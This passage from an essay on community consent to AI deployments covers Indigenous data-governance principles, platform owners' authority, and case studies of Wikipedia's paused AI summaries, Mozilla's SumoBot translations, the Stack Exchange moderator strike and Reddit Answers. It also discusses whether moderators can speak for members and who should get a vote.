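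Borrowing the language may also weaken it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre trademarked OCAP after finding that researchers and others were distorting its meaning, and it insists that the principles belong to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general. If an AI company claimed the "free, prior and informed consent" of a gaming forum because three moderators had agreed, the phrase would be less useful to a tribe trying to keep a mine off its land.

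Collective ownership makes sense for a people's genealogy or language, but it could harm forum members. If a subreddit owned its members' posts collectively, its moderators might try to stop a member from republishing her own essay elsewhere.

But many of the reasons for the procedures do not depend on a group being a people. The Havasupai research harmed people who had never given blood, went beyond what donors thought they had agreed to, and led at least one donor to avoid a clinic. A secret study of a support forum could do the equivalent of all three. Mozilla has shown interest in adapting Te Hiku's approach. Its Common Voice project collects donated speech in many languages, and in 2021 it began exploring a licence that would give language communities more control over what they donate.

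OCAP's principle of control suggests that a deployer can ask a community before the design is fixed. If a company asks a forum for diabetics about a chatbot while it is still deciding whether to store messages, the members can influence that decision. The moderators of r/changemyview were not consulted before researchers ran an AI experiment on their forum.

The principle of using a group's own decision-making process also applies to online communities that have one. A company that wants to add an AI tool to a wiki should raise it on the editors' usual discussion pages rather than run its own poll that is more likely to approve it. The Declaration offers little help to a forum without such a process because it presupposes institutions. The Māori principle that vaguer consent requires stronger governance is more useful there, and would favour a small, reversible trial with outside oversight.

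The deployer must also be prepared to accept a refusal, even from a hobby forum. A deployer that would go ahead regardless is informing the community, not asking for its consent. But a forum's refusal carries less weight than a tribe's, because a tribe that refuses is exercising political authority it never gave up. If a forum refuses to let researchers study scams on it, the refusal protects its members' interests, and the interests of the scammers' victims may sometimes outweigh them.

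Sharing benefits is easy to copy in principle. Under Te Hiku's licence, benefits go back to the people the data came from, and a company that trains on a programming forum could give its members free use of the model or pay for volunteers' tools. It is harder to decide who should receive the money when thousands of contributors have left and nobody holds an account in the community's name. A payment to the moderators might also buy their agreement without benefiting the members.

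Control over later use is the hardest part to transfer to online communities. Te Hiku can set conditions because it keeps the recordings on its own machines. Reddit stores its users' posts and sells access to them. The members of a subreddit could post a notice forbidding AI training, but like a Local Contexts label, it would inform honest researchers and stop nobody else. A community that wants Te Hiku's degree of control would have to host its own conversations.

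## May the platform's owner decide?

Unless a community hosts its own platform, the platform's owner can turn on an AI feature for every member at once. Owners rarely ask first, and their argument for not asking is stronger than critics usually admit.

### The owner's case

The owner pays for the servers and staff, and members are like guests, who normally follow the house rules. Members accepted terms of service that let the owner change the service. The owner also carries most of the legal risk. If an AI summary defames someone, the claimant will sue the company and is unlikely to pursue an anonymous moderator.

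Owners can also claim to represent readers who never post. Volunteers work on what interests them, which may not be what readers need. In July 2025 a German newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, checked over 1,000 random articles on the German Wikipedia and found problems in more than a third, with outdated information in at least a fifth. Smallbones and Kolbe (2025), in *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*, report that the site has about half as many volunteers and about four times as many articles as in 2008. An AI tool that regular editors dislike might still help someone who only wants a correct figure.

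Finally, members who dislike a website can leave by closing the tab, which is easier than emigrating to escape a law. This also supports the argument from the terms of service, because members who never read the terms can still leave when the owner does something unwelcome.

### Do the terms of service count as consent?

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the students missed that clause. Philosophers who think consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand the terms might still hold the students to most of them. But a member who joined a forum in 2012 could have read every line of its terms without learning that a language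 model would one day summarise her posts.

Platform owners reserve the right to amend the terms and treat continued use as acceptance. American courts have set some limits on this. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking. An email announcing the change would solve that problem, but a member of ten years would still have to accept the change or give up her account.

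The terms often lack revocability too. Reddit's user agreement takes a perpetual and irrevocable licence to what members post.

Accepting the terms shows that members know the owner runs the software. That seems enough to count as consent to a spam filter or a faster search engine, which any user would expect the owner to manage. But acceptance is weak evidence that members agree to anything that would surprise most of them.

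The argument from property has a similar limit. Mozilla owns the servers that hold its help pages, but volunteers wrote many of the translations. Its position is like that of a landlord who may repaint a village hall without asking the choir that rehearses there, but may not rewrite the choir's music. Legal responsibility also supports some decisions better than others. It gives an owner good reason to remove illegal posts, with AI if necessary, but no law requires an encyclopedia to add AI summaries.

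### Leaving alone and leaving together

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A shop's dissatisfied customers mostly leave, while family members mostly argue.

The threat of members leaving restrains a platform's owner only if leaving is easy. On a forum for parents of children with a rare disease, for example, a mother who leaves loses the other parents, who were her reason for joining. Even if all of them preferred a new site, each would want the others to go first, and the owner would keep years of their answers. A community can therefore remain on a site that nearly all its members would leave if they could move together, so steady traffic is not reliable evidence that they approve of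 the owner's decisions.

Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave when they have somewhere else to go. That leaves fewer capable people to complain on behalf of those who stay. Loyalty can delay this, since attached members try to fix a place before they give up on it. So an owner should expect the loudest objections to come from members who want to stay.

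Communities occasionally move together. In 2002 many editors of the Spanish Wikipedia copied its articles to a new site, *Enciclopedia Libre*, because they feared that the owner would introduce advertising. The articles' free licence allowed this. The threat of such a split gives wiki editors more influence over the owner than most communities have. The members of a subreddit could agree to meet elsewhere, but they could not lawfully copy the whole archive without permission from everyone who wrote it.

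### Wikipedia's AI summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, proposed putting short AI-written versions in simpler language at the top of articles to help readers who find the articles too long or difficult. Readers would open one by tapping an arrow, and a tag would mark it as "unverified" until editors could check it.

*Simple Article Summaries*, the project's own page on MediaWiki, describes three earlier steps. In August 2024, people at Wikimania, the annual conference for Wikipedia volunteers, discussed how AI could rework existing articles. They saw potential, but wanted some editorial control and a clear label on anything AI had produced. In October, eight people tried a prototype with a summary of the dopamine article. They trusted it and found it easy to use. In December, users of a browser extension opened the summary on 8 percent of the 10,198 page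 views that offered one. Of the 101 who answered a question about whether it was useful, three quarters said yes.

The next step was a two-week trial in June 2025 for a small share of readers on the mobile site, who would have to opt in. The Foundation would count it a success if readers opened more than 4 percent of the summaries and did not read less of Wikipedia as a result.

Reports disagree about whether the trial ever started. A news item, *Wikipedia halts experiment with AI-generated article summaries*, says it started on 2 June. ITC.ua's *Wikipedia suspends AI article summarization project* gives that as the date of the announcement, though its wording could also refer to the launch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, the original report, quotes an editor begging the Foundation not to run a test that had not yet begun. The Foundation said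 a day later that it would pause the launch. It most likely announced the trial on 2 June and paused it on 3 June, before any mobile reader had seen a summary.

The editor quoted by 404 Media predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". Another complained that the plan would put the work of one unreliable editor, the AI, at the top of every article and give the other editors no control over what it wrote. Some thought the sample summary did not match its article. A few saw possible benefits but wanted the Foundation to go about it differently.

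The complaint about control was fair. Editors at Wikimania had asked for a way to correct or flag AI text, but the Foundation planned to study editing only in a later experiment. Its survey of editors in four languages offered ways to add, remove and check summaries, options that only made sense if there were going to be summaries. *Wikimedia Foundation's plans to introduce AI-generated article summaries to Wikipedia* quotes an editor who filled in the survey and found no space to say that the example was almost insultingly simple. Volunteers normally need other volunteers' approval to run an editing bot on Wikipedia, but the Foundation had not required itself to get such approval.

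If owners may ever test AI without asking the community, this trial was a good candidate. It was short and labelled, and it would not have changed the text of any article. Readers would have agreed to see a summary by opting in and tapping the arrow. The editors who objected were also a tiny, self-selected part of a community with hundreds of millions of readers.

A project manager conceded that the Foundation "could have done a better job introducing this idea" to editors in March. The Foundation said it was still interested in AI summaries but had no plans to introduce them without involving editors. It thus promised to consult editors but not to give them a veto. There has been no known launch since. The Foundation still has its original worry. In MediaWiki's *Reader Experiments*, Foundation staff explain that people increasingly get information from chatbots and social media, so Wikipedia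 can no longer count on a supply of new readers, some of whom become editors.

Another dispute that summer showed how confusion can arise when an owner does not make clear what is still undecided. A Foundation task force of trustees and volunteers recommended closing Wikinews, a volunteer news site, and invited comments. More than 100 editors joined a discussion of nearly 90,000 words. According to Kolbe, HaeB and colleagues (2025), in *Is no WikiNews good WikiNews?*, there was confusion about whether the task force had already made its final decision.

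### Mozilla's translation bot

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has a support site called SUMO where volunteers write help pages and translate them from English. Each language has its own team. The Japanese team was among the oldest, at more than two decades, according to Linuxiac's *AI Controversy Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community*.

Mozilla's innovation team had earlier tried machine translation with volunteer translators in a two-week experiment and asked whether it made their work easier. The volunteers fully translated 62 of 72 priority articles and rated their satisfaction at 4.75 out of 7.

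The 2025 version worked differently. Mozilla announced it in August and enabled it for Italian and Spanish in September. On 22 October a program called SumoBot began translating and approving Japanese pages on the live site. Thirteen days later the team's leader, who goes by marsf, declared the Japanese community at an end. The announcement, reposted as *Japanese Mozilla volunteer translation team disbands as AI translation destroyed their work*, made these complaints:

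- The bot ignored the team's translation guidelines and the ways it had adapted pages for Japanese users.
- It approved its own translations of archived articles immediately, and other updates after 72 hours, which left no time to train newcomers on them.
- It had overridden more than 300 articles.
- Mozilla had run it on the live site without a trial on a test server, and without the team's acceptance or control.

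The leader resigned, forbade Mozilla to train AI on the translations and asked it to remove them from any system already trained on them. The announcement left Japanese volunteers free to continue individually. It says "we decided" but does not explain how the team decided or how many people took part.

A Mozilla employee replied that she was sorry for how the leader felt and offered a call to understand the problem. Programmers argued about this reply on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread copied on frontpage. Some thought a call was a reasonable first step because complaints such as "it doesn't follow our guidelines" were too vague to act on. Others answered that the guidelines were public and that Mozilla should have restored the pages before asking for a conversation. One pointed out that Mozilla's site publishes its articles under a Creative Commons licence, which weakens the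 leader's demand about training. The licence doesn't affect the complaint about overwritten pages, because it lets people reuse a text but doesn't entitle them to replace it on the site its authors maintain.

Other language teams discussed the bot in the thread for Mozilla's *Community call* (2025), an online meeting on 19 November. Michele Rodaro, who looks after the Italian pages, found the bot's translations of new articles quite accurate but had problems with its updates. The bot had deleted a link that Rodaro added to explain "tenant" to less experienced readers. Rodaro had also spent a long time training two new translators, who lost interest because the bot took over each article seconds after the English version changed. Rodaro wanted each community to decide whether to use machine translation, or to use it only for a backlog.

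Another translator said automatic translation would make them feel like a backup. But one contributor asked Mozilla to extend it to minority languages, and another was content for machines to translate everything if the English originals were good.

Mozilla kept control. *Mozilla Support Update*, summarising a critic's account of the meeting, reports that Mozilla confirmed volunteers could not turn the bot off and that the American English articles would be the authoritative version. Mozilla did publish a fuller explanation of how the bot worked. In *Introducing the Machine Translation documentation*, Kiki told volunteers that the explanation had taken two weeks to prepare. By the time it was published, the bot had been running for months in some languages.

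Volunteers now have seven days to approve, edit or reject a translation of an active article. If nobody acts, the system publishes it, labelled as AI-translated. Translations of archived articles still go live immediately. Mozilla's *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?* describes this under the words "Community stays in control", but volunteers control only the translations they have time to check. The bot can translate up to 12 active articles a day from a language's backlog, or 84 a week, and some languages depend on one or two people. If the English article changes during the seven days, the bot produces a new translation and the wait starts again, according to Mozilla's *Understanding Machine Translation automated review process*.

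Mozilla's best defence is the benefit to readers. In its main languages, the share of help content that was up to date rose from 38 to 96 percent, according to Mozilla's *What's up with SUMO* (2026). That is a large gain for someone whose browser has stopped working, although an up-to-date page can still be confusing. Volunteers did not leave in large numbers overall. In the second half of 2025, 314 people wrote translations, 55 percent more than in the first half, and human revisions rose by 38 percent, though some of those may have been corrections to the bot's work. Mozilla admitted that the launch had "bumps" but did not mention the Japanese team.

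The benefit to readers doesn't justify every part of the design, however. One translator suggested giving volunteers seven days to translate an article and using the bot only if they hadn't. If the bot's version then went live at once, an untranslated article would still appear on the seventh day, as it does under Mozilla's rule. Reviewers would lose the chance to check that version before publication, and volunteers would lose a draft to work from. But translators who enjoy the work could have kept doing it with little harm to readers. Mozilla could have learned this by asking the teams before it switched the bot on.

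### Stack Exchange and Reddit Answers

At Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, volunteers wanted to keep AI out and the owner overruled them. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the network's largest site, Stack Overflow, banned answers written by the chatbot. At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators that in most cases they could no longer remove posts on suspicion that AI had written them. It argued that moderators could not reliably recognise AI text and were suspending innocent people. Moderators replied that their private instructions were stricter than the public policy, and that wrong answers would now accumulate.

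Many moderators went on strike on 5 June. They stopped handling reports from users, and the volunteers behind a tool that detects spam across the network joined them. The strike ended in early August after negotiations with representatives the strikers had chosen. The two sides agreed on what evidence would justify removing a suspected AI answer, and the company promised to consult moderators before changing moderation policy. The company's concern about false accusations had merit, and the settlement addressed it better than either the original ban or the company's order had.

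Reddit's moderators had less influence over Reddit Answers, the search feature that writes replies from members' posts. In autumn 2025 Reddit began showing related AI answers inside ordinary discussions. A moderator of a forum for family doctors found the feature suggesting kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, to people asking about pain. Another answer cited a user who recommended heroin. In October, 404 Media reported that moderators could not switch the feature off in their own communities. In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers in discussions of sensitive topics.

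Reddit Answers left out private communities, so a forum could in principle have avoided being included by going private. But since 2024 moderators have needed Reddit's approval to do that, and a private forum cannot help the strangers it exists for. The doctors' moderators could delete a member's post that recommended kratom, but not the same advice when it came from the platform.

### What European law requires of owners

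The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the first group of very large online platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since 17 February 2024. Article 14 requires owners to explain in clear language how they restrict what users post, including any use of algorithms to moderate it, and to tell users about significant changes to these terms. They must apply the restrictions with due regard for users' fundamental rights. Under Article 20, all but small companies must let users appeal moderation decisions, and may not leave the appeal entirely to a machine. Several of these duties therefore apply when an owner deploys an AI moderator, but few apply to an AI summary that restricts nobody's posts.

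The largest platforms, including Wikipedia, must also assess risks to society before they launch a feature that could seriously affect those risks. Under Recital 90, they should involve representatives of their users in this assessment "where appropriate". This is the closest the Act comes to a requirement to consult a community, but recitals only help interpret a law and don't create duties of their own.

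The AI Act's disclosure rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also make AI-generated text and images detectable as such by software, though a later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to comply. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Wikipedia's "unverified" tag would probably have met this last requirement, which would not apply to many browser help pages.

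Neither Act requires an owner to obtain a community's agreement. Both give rights mainly to individuals, such as the right to know that a machine wrote something or to appeal against the removal of a post. An owner can comply with both Acts and still switch on a labelled AI feature that every regular user of a forum opposes.

### Leverage and rights

Wikimedia paused within a day, and Stack Exchange compromised after two months. Mozilla extended its deadline but kept the bot running, and Reddit only narrowed where its feature appeared. These outcomes reflect how much each owner needed the people who objected, not how much the volunteers stood to lose. Wikipedia's editors faced a short, optional trial, while Mozilla's bot had already overridden hundreds of the Japanese translators' pages.

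Volunteers have leverage because a site needs their labour and they can withdraw it without losing a salary. They also have knowledge that is hard to replace, such as which sources are unreliable or how Japanese users describe a frozen screen. On its page for new translators, Mozilla says that more than half of Firefox users speak a language other than English and that "we depend on contributors like you". SumoBot reduced that dependence. When an AI system does the volunteers' work, the owner has less reason to listen to their views on the system. Reddit Answers draws on posts that members have already written, so a strike would take a long time to hurt it.

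Having leverage over a decision does not give a group the right to make it. A builder who stops work halfway through a kitchen has leverage over the family but no right to choose the tiles. Wikipedia's editors could block a feature that readers would have liked, and the readers had no comparable way to insist on it. If the Japanese team had a right to a say over its pages, it kept that right even after losing its leverage when Mozilla found a cheaper translator.

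Whether volunteers have such a right is disputed. Their labour alone is a weak basis for one. Sorting tins at a food bank does not entitle people to run it, and wiki contributors gave their text away under a licence that allows anyone to change it. The owner's conduct is a better basis. For years Mozilla let language teams write their guidelines, train newcomers and approve each other's work, and people gave up evenings because they were responsible for the result. An owner who has encouraged volunteers to rely on such an arrangement owes them warning, a real hearing and time to propose alternatives before ending it. Whether it also owes them a veto is less clear, because the pages exist for readers who may badly need them.

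The owner's obligations should depend on what volunteers are doing. Where a language has no translators, a labelled machine translation does not override anyone's work and gives readers a page they would otherwise lack. Italian translations, however, were already complete and current, so the bot had the least to offer Italian readers, and it discouraged Italian translators more than any others.

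## Can moderators speak for the members?

A company or researcher who wants a community's agreement usually writes to its moderators. They are easy to find and know the forum well, but on most platforms the members did not choose them.

### How moderators gain office

On Reddit, whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and invites others, who may invite more. Reddit ranks the team by seniority, and moderators can normally remove only those ranked below them. The top moderator can therefore remove all the others. Members who want a moderator removed can only complain to Reddit, which sometimes replaces moderators who have abandoned a subreddit or broken the site's rules.

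Nathan Schneider (2024), in *Governable Spaces*, calls this pattern "implicit feudalism". Founders and the people they appoint control the community, make decisions largely out of sight and can silence critics. Members who object can leave or appeal to the platform's owner. The feudalism is implicit because platform companies talk about participation but build software that gives administrators every important control. Schneider uses "feudalism" as a metaphor, admits he prefers democracy, and grants that one-person rule may suit a new community.

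The pattern once had a practical basis. In the 1980s, a bulletin board often ran on a computer in somebody's home. The owner supplied the machine and the phone line and might be liable for what callers posted, so it made sense for the owner to have the last word. A subreddit runs on Reddit's machines, so its founder has no such claim. Schneider thinks platforms kept the arrangement because moderators accept power over a community in place of wages.

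Some communities elect their leaders. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, elect a project leader under a written constitution, and Wikipedia's editors elect their administrators. When the founder of the programming language Python stepped down in 2018, its developers compared several systems of governance and chose an elected council of five. Elected leaders have a better claim than appointed ones to accept or refuse a deployment on the community's behalf, but only active contributors vote, and far more people read the encyclopedia or use the software.

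### What happens as communities grow

A community that started under one person could later share power by appointing more people. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested whether wikis do this. They looked for the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as a membership organisation grows, a small group takes control and its interests drift away from those of the other members.

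Shaw and Hill started with 76,473 wikis that the company Wikia hosted, on subjects such as video games, television and food. They kept the one percent with the most contributors and dropped those with damaged records, which left 683. They had every edit to each one up to April 2010. The software allowed any number of administrators at no cost, so a growing wiki could easily have appointed more.

Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. If one wiki had ten times as many contributors as another, its odds of appointing an administrator in a given week were about 38 percent lower, other things being equal. Administrators of larger wikis also made a larger share of the edits to the pages where a community settles its policies, and more often undid the work of experienced contributors. One wiki about Seattle kept gaining contributors until 2010 but appointed no administrators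 after late 2005.

Shaw and Hill note that the effects on policy pages and undone edits were small, only fractions of an edit per week. An administrator who undoes an expert's edit may also be right. Schneider doubts that any law explains the pattern, because the wikis' software gave the founding administrator every power from the start. Whichever explanation is correct, the people who answer a deployer's email on behalf of a large, old community may have taken office when it was much smaller.

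### What could give a moderator standing?

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reviews, distinguished several meanings of "representative". Two concern the representative's formal position. Authorisation is the process by which representatives get their role, and accountability is the power of the people they represent to punish them or make them respond. Elections provide both. Moderators get their role from the founder or other moderators, and members cannot vote them out.

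However, accountability can also mean explaining one's decisions. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates this from being open to punishment for them, and argues that explanation can provide most of the accountability needed when people have picked a representative who already wants what they want. Moderators often explain themselves, as the r/changemyview team did when it told members about the Zurich experiment. Many are also enthusiasts who share the members' aims. But the members did not pick them, so nothing in the selection process ensures that moderators share those aims.

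Pitkin's other senses of representation do not require an election. A representative may resemble the people they represent, be accepted by them or act in their interests. A moderator with no formal mandate could represent members well in all three senses, but a deployer would need evidence that they do.

In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a matter of public interest, although no regular procedure gave them that role. If a woman complains about her own street at a council meeting and the councillors take her to be speaking for the neighbourhood, they have made her its representative, even if she didn't intend it. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, notes that some people get the role over their own protests or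 without knowing it.

By this account, a company makes a forum's moderators the community's representatives when it writes to them and treats their reply as the community's answer. This explains how moderators come to speak for the members, but being treated as representatives doesn't entitle them to consent on the members' behalf. If it did, a company could get permission from anyone it chose to ask.

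Moderators are partly formal representatives, since they hold a title and real powers. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin 2021) treats formality as a matter of degree. It depends on whether a regular procedure authorises the representative, whether it is clear who belongs to the group, whether a reliable mechanism holds the representative to account, and whether written norms govern the relationship. An open subreddit has written rules, but they mostly govern the members. It has no settled list of members and no procedure for them to appoint or remove a moderator.

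### A moderator's duties when a company asks

Salkin worries about spokespeople who make concessions for others. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in the American South that the wisest of his race saw agitation for social equality as folly, and he pledged Black Americans' patient help to white southerners. Black Americans had not elected him to make these concessions. Salkin responds to this danger by setting out duties that spokespeople owe the people they represent. These duties would apply to the moderators of a chronic-pain forum if, for example, a company offered them a labelled chatbot to answer posts at night.

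A representative's first duty is to consult members as well as circumstances allow, which need not mean reaching everyone. Before the Montgomery bus boycott, the organisers could not ask each of about 40,000 Black riders, so they asked people who spoke for different parts of the community. The moderators could pin a post about the chatbot and write to some newcomers and night-time posters. They should not treat silence as strong evidence of agreement, because people in severe pain may have missed the post or lack the energy to argue.

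They should also disclose the offer, preferably before answering it. Martin Luther King published details of closed-door talks with city officials and the bus company, which the boycotters might otherwise never have learned. The moderators could likewise post the company's proposal, including what the chatbot would store and whether the company had offered them anything in return.

Representatives must also welcome criticism. This matters especially for moderators because, unlike most spokespeople, they can delete it. An anonymous feedback form would help members who fear a ban. Finally, Salkin would have representatives train people who could replace or even challenge them, so that the group does not depend on one person.

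Salkin adds an outward duty to use the position to oppose injustices the group suffers. For example, the moderators might press the company to fix a chatbot that treats patients as drug seekers. If the duties conflict, those owed to the members normally come first, so a moderator who is sure the chatbot would help still has to ask the members about it.

Salkin argues for these duties in the case of oppressed and marginalised groups. Patients whose doctors do not believe them may be such a group, but collectors of mechanical keyboards are not. The collectors' moderators still owe their members some openness, because they have power that the members cannot check, though these members have less to lose. A moderator who fulfils every duty has consulted the members well but still does not have their agreement.

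### How closely do moderators reflect members?

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few direct measurements, and it covers the forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their experiment. It reports a survey sent to 8,376 people who had commented there in March and April 2022. All 798 people who completed it lived in the United States.

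More than 70 percent of participants rated their support for four of the forum's five commenting rules at least 4 out of 5. Participants also saw comments that other users had reported and said whether they would remove them. The correlation between members' opinions and the moderators' actual decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Members were not much better at predicting the moderators' decisions. They expected moderators to remove 39 percent of the comments reported for failing to challenge the original post, but the moderators had removed 80 percent.

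This doesn't show that the moderators were defying the community, because members often had no single opinion. Two members who judged the same comment disagreed 30 percent of the time. Reported comments are also more contentious than most. When four of the moderators rejudged a sample of past comments, they disagreed with the original decisions 26 percent of the time, nearly as often as members did. Much of the mismatch may come from rules that are hard to apply consistently.

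In the survey, the most active members supported all five rules more strongly than others, while people whose comments moderators had removed supported them less. A moderator who asks only the regulars about a proposal may therefore get a more favourable answer than the whole forum would give. The survey left out people who read without commenting.

It also contained no question about AI and took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether members would have wanted their moderators to turn the Zurich researchers away. But it does suggest that moderators should not assume that members who support a general policy will support each decision made under it. Members might back a rule that allows labelled bots with the moderators' approval and still dislike the first bot the moderators approve.

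A broader study by Weld and co-authors, summarised by Koshy and colleagues, compared the values of moderators and users across many subreddits. Moderators tended to care more than users about diversity and less about democracy. This difference is little evidence of how the two groups would differ on any particular decision, but it weakens the case for treating moderators as a substitute for asking the members.

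Written rules are another possible guide to a community's wishes. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of public, English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among the subreddits in both collections, the share with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2 percent. Such rules were much more common in large subreddits, including 17 percent of the biggest one percent. They ranged from outright bans to requirements to disclose AI use. They covered images more often than other material, and the most common concerns were quality and authenticity.

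AI rules were most common in forums about art and celebrities and less common in those for social support, where an undisclosed bot might do the most harm. A deployer should not take the lack of a rule in a grief forum as permission, since the moderators may never have considered the question. Where a rule exists, it reflects the moderators' decision and may not match what members think. Rules also usually govern what members post, so a rule that allows AI-generated pictures does not settle whether a company may run an AI account.

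### Why refusing is easier to justify than accepting

Moderators may be entitled to refuse an AI system on the members' behalf even if they are not entitled to accept one. The caretaker of a block of flats can turn a salesman away at the door but cannot sign a contract for the tenants. If moderators refuse a company that wants to profile members, each member keeps the protection she already had, whereas accepting would give up some protection that only she is entitled to give up. Similarly, gatekeepers in cluster randomised trials can refuse a study on behalf of the people in their cluster but cannot consent for them.

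A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval. Moderators who turn down a useful chatbot can let it in later. If they let in a harmful one, they cannot retrieve the messages it has already sent to the company's servers, or quickly restore members' confidence that they are talking to people.

Members who want AI can usually find it elsewhere. They can ask a chatbot about a rash in another tab, for example, but members who want to talk only to people have no such alternative once the forum has let AI accounts in. This argument is weaker for tools that depend on the forum, such as an AI search of its archive.

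Moderators' own interests are another reason to be wary when they accept a deployment. A deployer can offer them tools, money or attention for agreeing. Even without such an offer, an AI moderator could save the team hours of work every week, while the members would suffer from its mistakes. However, moderators also have selfish reasons to refuse. Koshy and colleagues approached the teams of 20 large subreddits, and only r/changemyview's agreed to every part of the study. Most of the others were uncomfortable about sharing private moderation records, which is understandable, but it meant nobody could measure how well those teams reflected their members.

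### When a refusal harms members

The main objection is that refusing AI can also change members' situation. In October 2026, a moderator of r/opensource, a forum about software whose code anyone may use and change, banned every project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) describes the other conditions that came with the ban. A project must be at least a year old and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting it needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a substantial record on the site. The moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks them for an exception.

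This excluded some people who did not use AI. One had maintained a package alone for nine years and could no longer post it because it had only one contributor. The announcement also told people who do not speak English to "find a different community", because the moderators could not tell AI-written text from AI-translated text. Another moderator objected to the language rule and said they had learned of the changes through the moderation system's notifications.

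The moderators estimated that they would receive 20 requests for exceptions a day, and volunteers cannot investigate the origins of every project. A project's age and number of contributors are much quicker to check. But even the moderator who announced the ban said there was no "objective" way to apply it, so members must depend on the judgement of a team that they did not choose and that disagreed about the rules.

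Even a milder policy can drive people away. On r/AskHistorians, Gilbert has seen members leave after moderators wrongly accused them of using AI.

These cases show that the argument for refusal is strongest when an outsider asks to bring an AI system into a forum, and much weaker when moderators forbid members to use AI themselves. A Portuguese-speaking programmer would have lost little if r/opensource had kept a company's chatbot out, but a ban on AI translation may take away her means of taking part. Moderators need to justify such a restriction on members as they would any other rule, with reasons that take account of the people it excludes.

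Moderators can also do harm by refusing an outsider. Suppose posts on a forum for people in crisis often go unanswered until morning, and the moderators reject a labelled bot that would only point people to a helpline. Someone who posts at 3 am may then wait hours for a reply, without knowing that the moderators rejected the bot. The moderators can still have good reasons, such as a concern that the bot might put off the volunteers who do answer at night. But they should tell members about the offer and reconsider if many of them want it. A vote could let members overrule the moderators.

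Moderators can also make refusals less harsh by keeping them narrow and allowing appeals. r/AskHistorians allows some uses of AI, and people whom its moderators wrongly accuse can at least appeal.

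## Who gets a say, and how are many answers combined?

A vote would let members overrule their moderators, but somebody first has to decide who may vote, and a vote cannot settle that without assuming an answer. Suppose a forum for people with migraine holds a poll on whether silent readers should have a say about a proposed chatbot. The silent readers will probably win only if they are allowed to answer the poll. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. According to the philosopher Arrhenius, they wrote very little about it until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s.

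### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest rule is one vote per account, which software can check instantly. But this includes people who joined years ago to ask one question, gives three votes to someone with three accounts, and leaves out everyone who reads without logging in.

A community can instead reserve the vote for contributors, such as people with at least 50 posts or edits. Contributors know the community well and would do most of the extra work if an AI system went wrong. But the people who depend on a forum most may write the least, like someone who reads the migraine forum during an attack and is too ill to post.

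Another rule would give a say to everyone the decision affects, including silent readers and even outsiders whose lives members discuss. But nobody could list these people before knowing the options, because different deployments affect different people. A bot that replies only when a member summons it might affect a few people a day, whereas a model trained on the archive could affect everyone mentioned in it.

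A community could also give a vote to everyone who is subject to its rules. This works well for decisions about an AI moderator, which would judge those people's posts. It works less well for AI search, because a stranger who follows bad advice from a search summary may never have been subject to the forum's rules.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, examines the last two rules, along with one based on shared identity, and argues that none of them works in general. People whose marriage proposals are turned down are deeply affected but get no vote on whom the other person marries. Job candidates get no vote on whom a university hires. Valentini argues that who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on local circumstances. Being affected gives people a claim to have the decision-maker consider their interests more often than it gives them a vote.

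On this view, a support forum that let only its hundred busiest members vote would ignore the people it exists to help. A software project has better reason to restrict the vote to contributors, because they have to maintain what it produces. However, Valentini's approach gives a deployer no formula, and members may disagree about what their community is for.

### Contributors and outsiders at KDE and GNOME

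The volunteers who make KDE, a free desktop for Linux computers, faced this problem in September 2026, when their maintainers were receiving a flood of poor AI-written code. In *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, the developer Nate Graham (2026) recounts drafting guidelines that would have let maintainers ignore or close such submissions. Mills (2026) reports in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned* that the draft allowed AI-assisted code if the contributor fully understood it, but banned AI-written replies to reviewers.

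Two people unknown to KDE's contributors began fighting in the discussion about the morality of AI, and one exposed the other's identity. KDE restricted comments to its developers and eventually banned both. Someone outside the project then started a petition that, Mills reports, demanded a complete ban on generative AI in KDE. Graham knew one of the signers and wrote that almost none were known contributors. KDE removed the draft policy and hid the whole topic, so people who wanted less AI in KDE had helped to stop a policy that would have restricted it.

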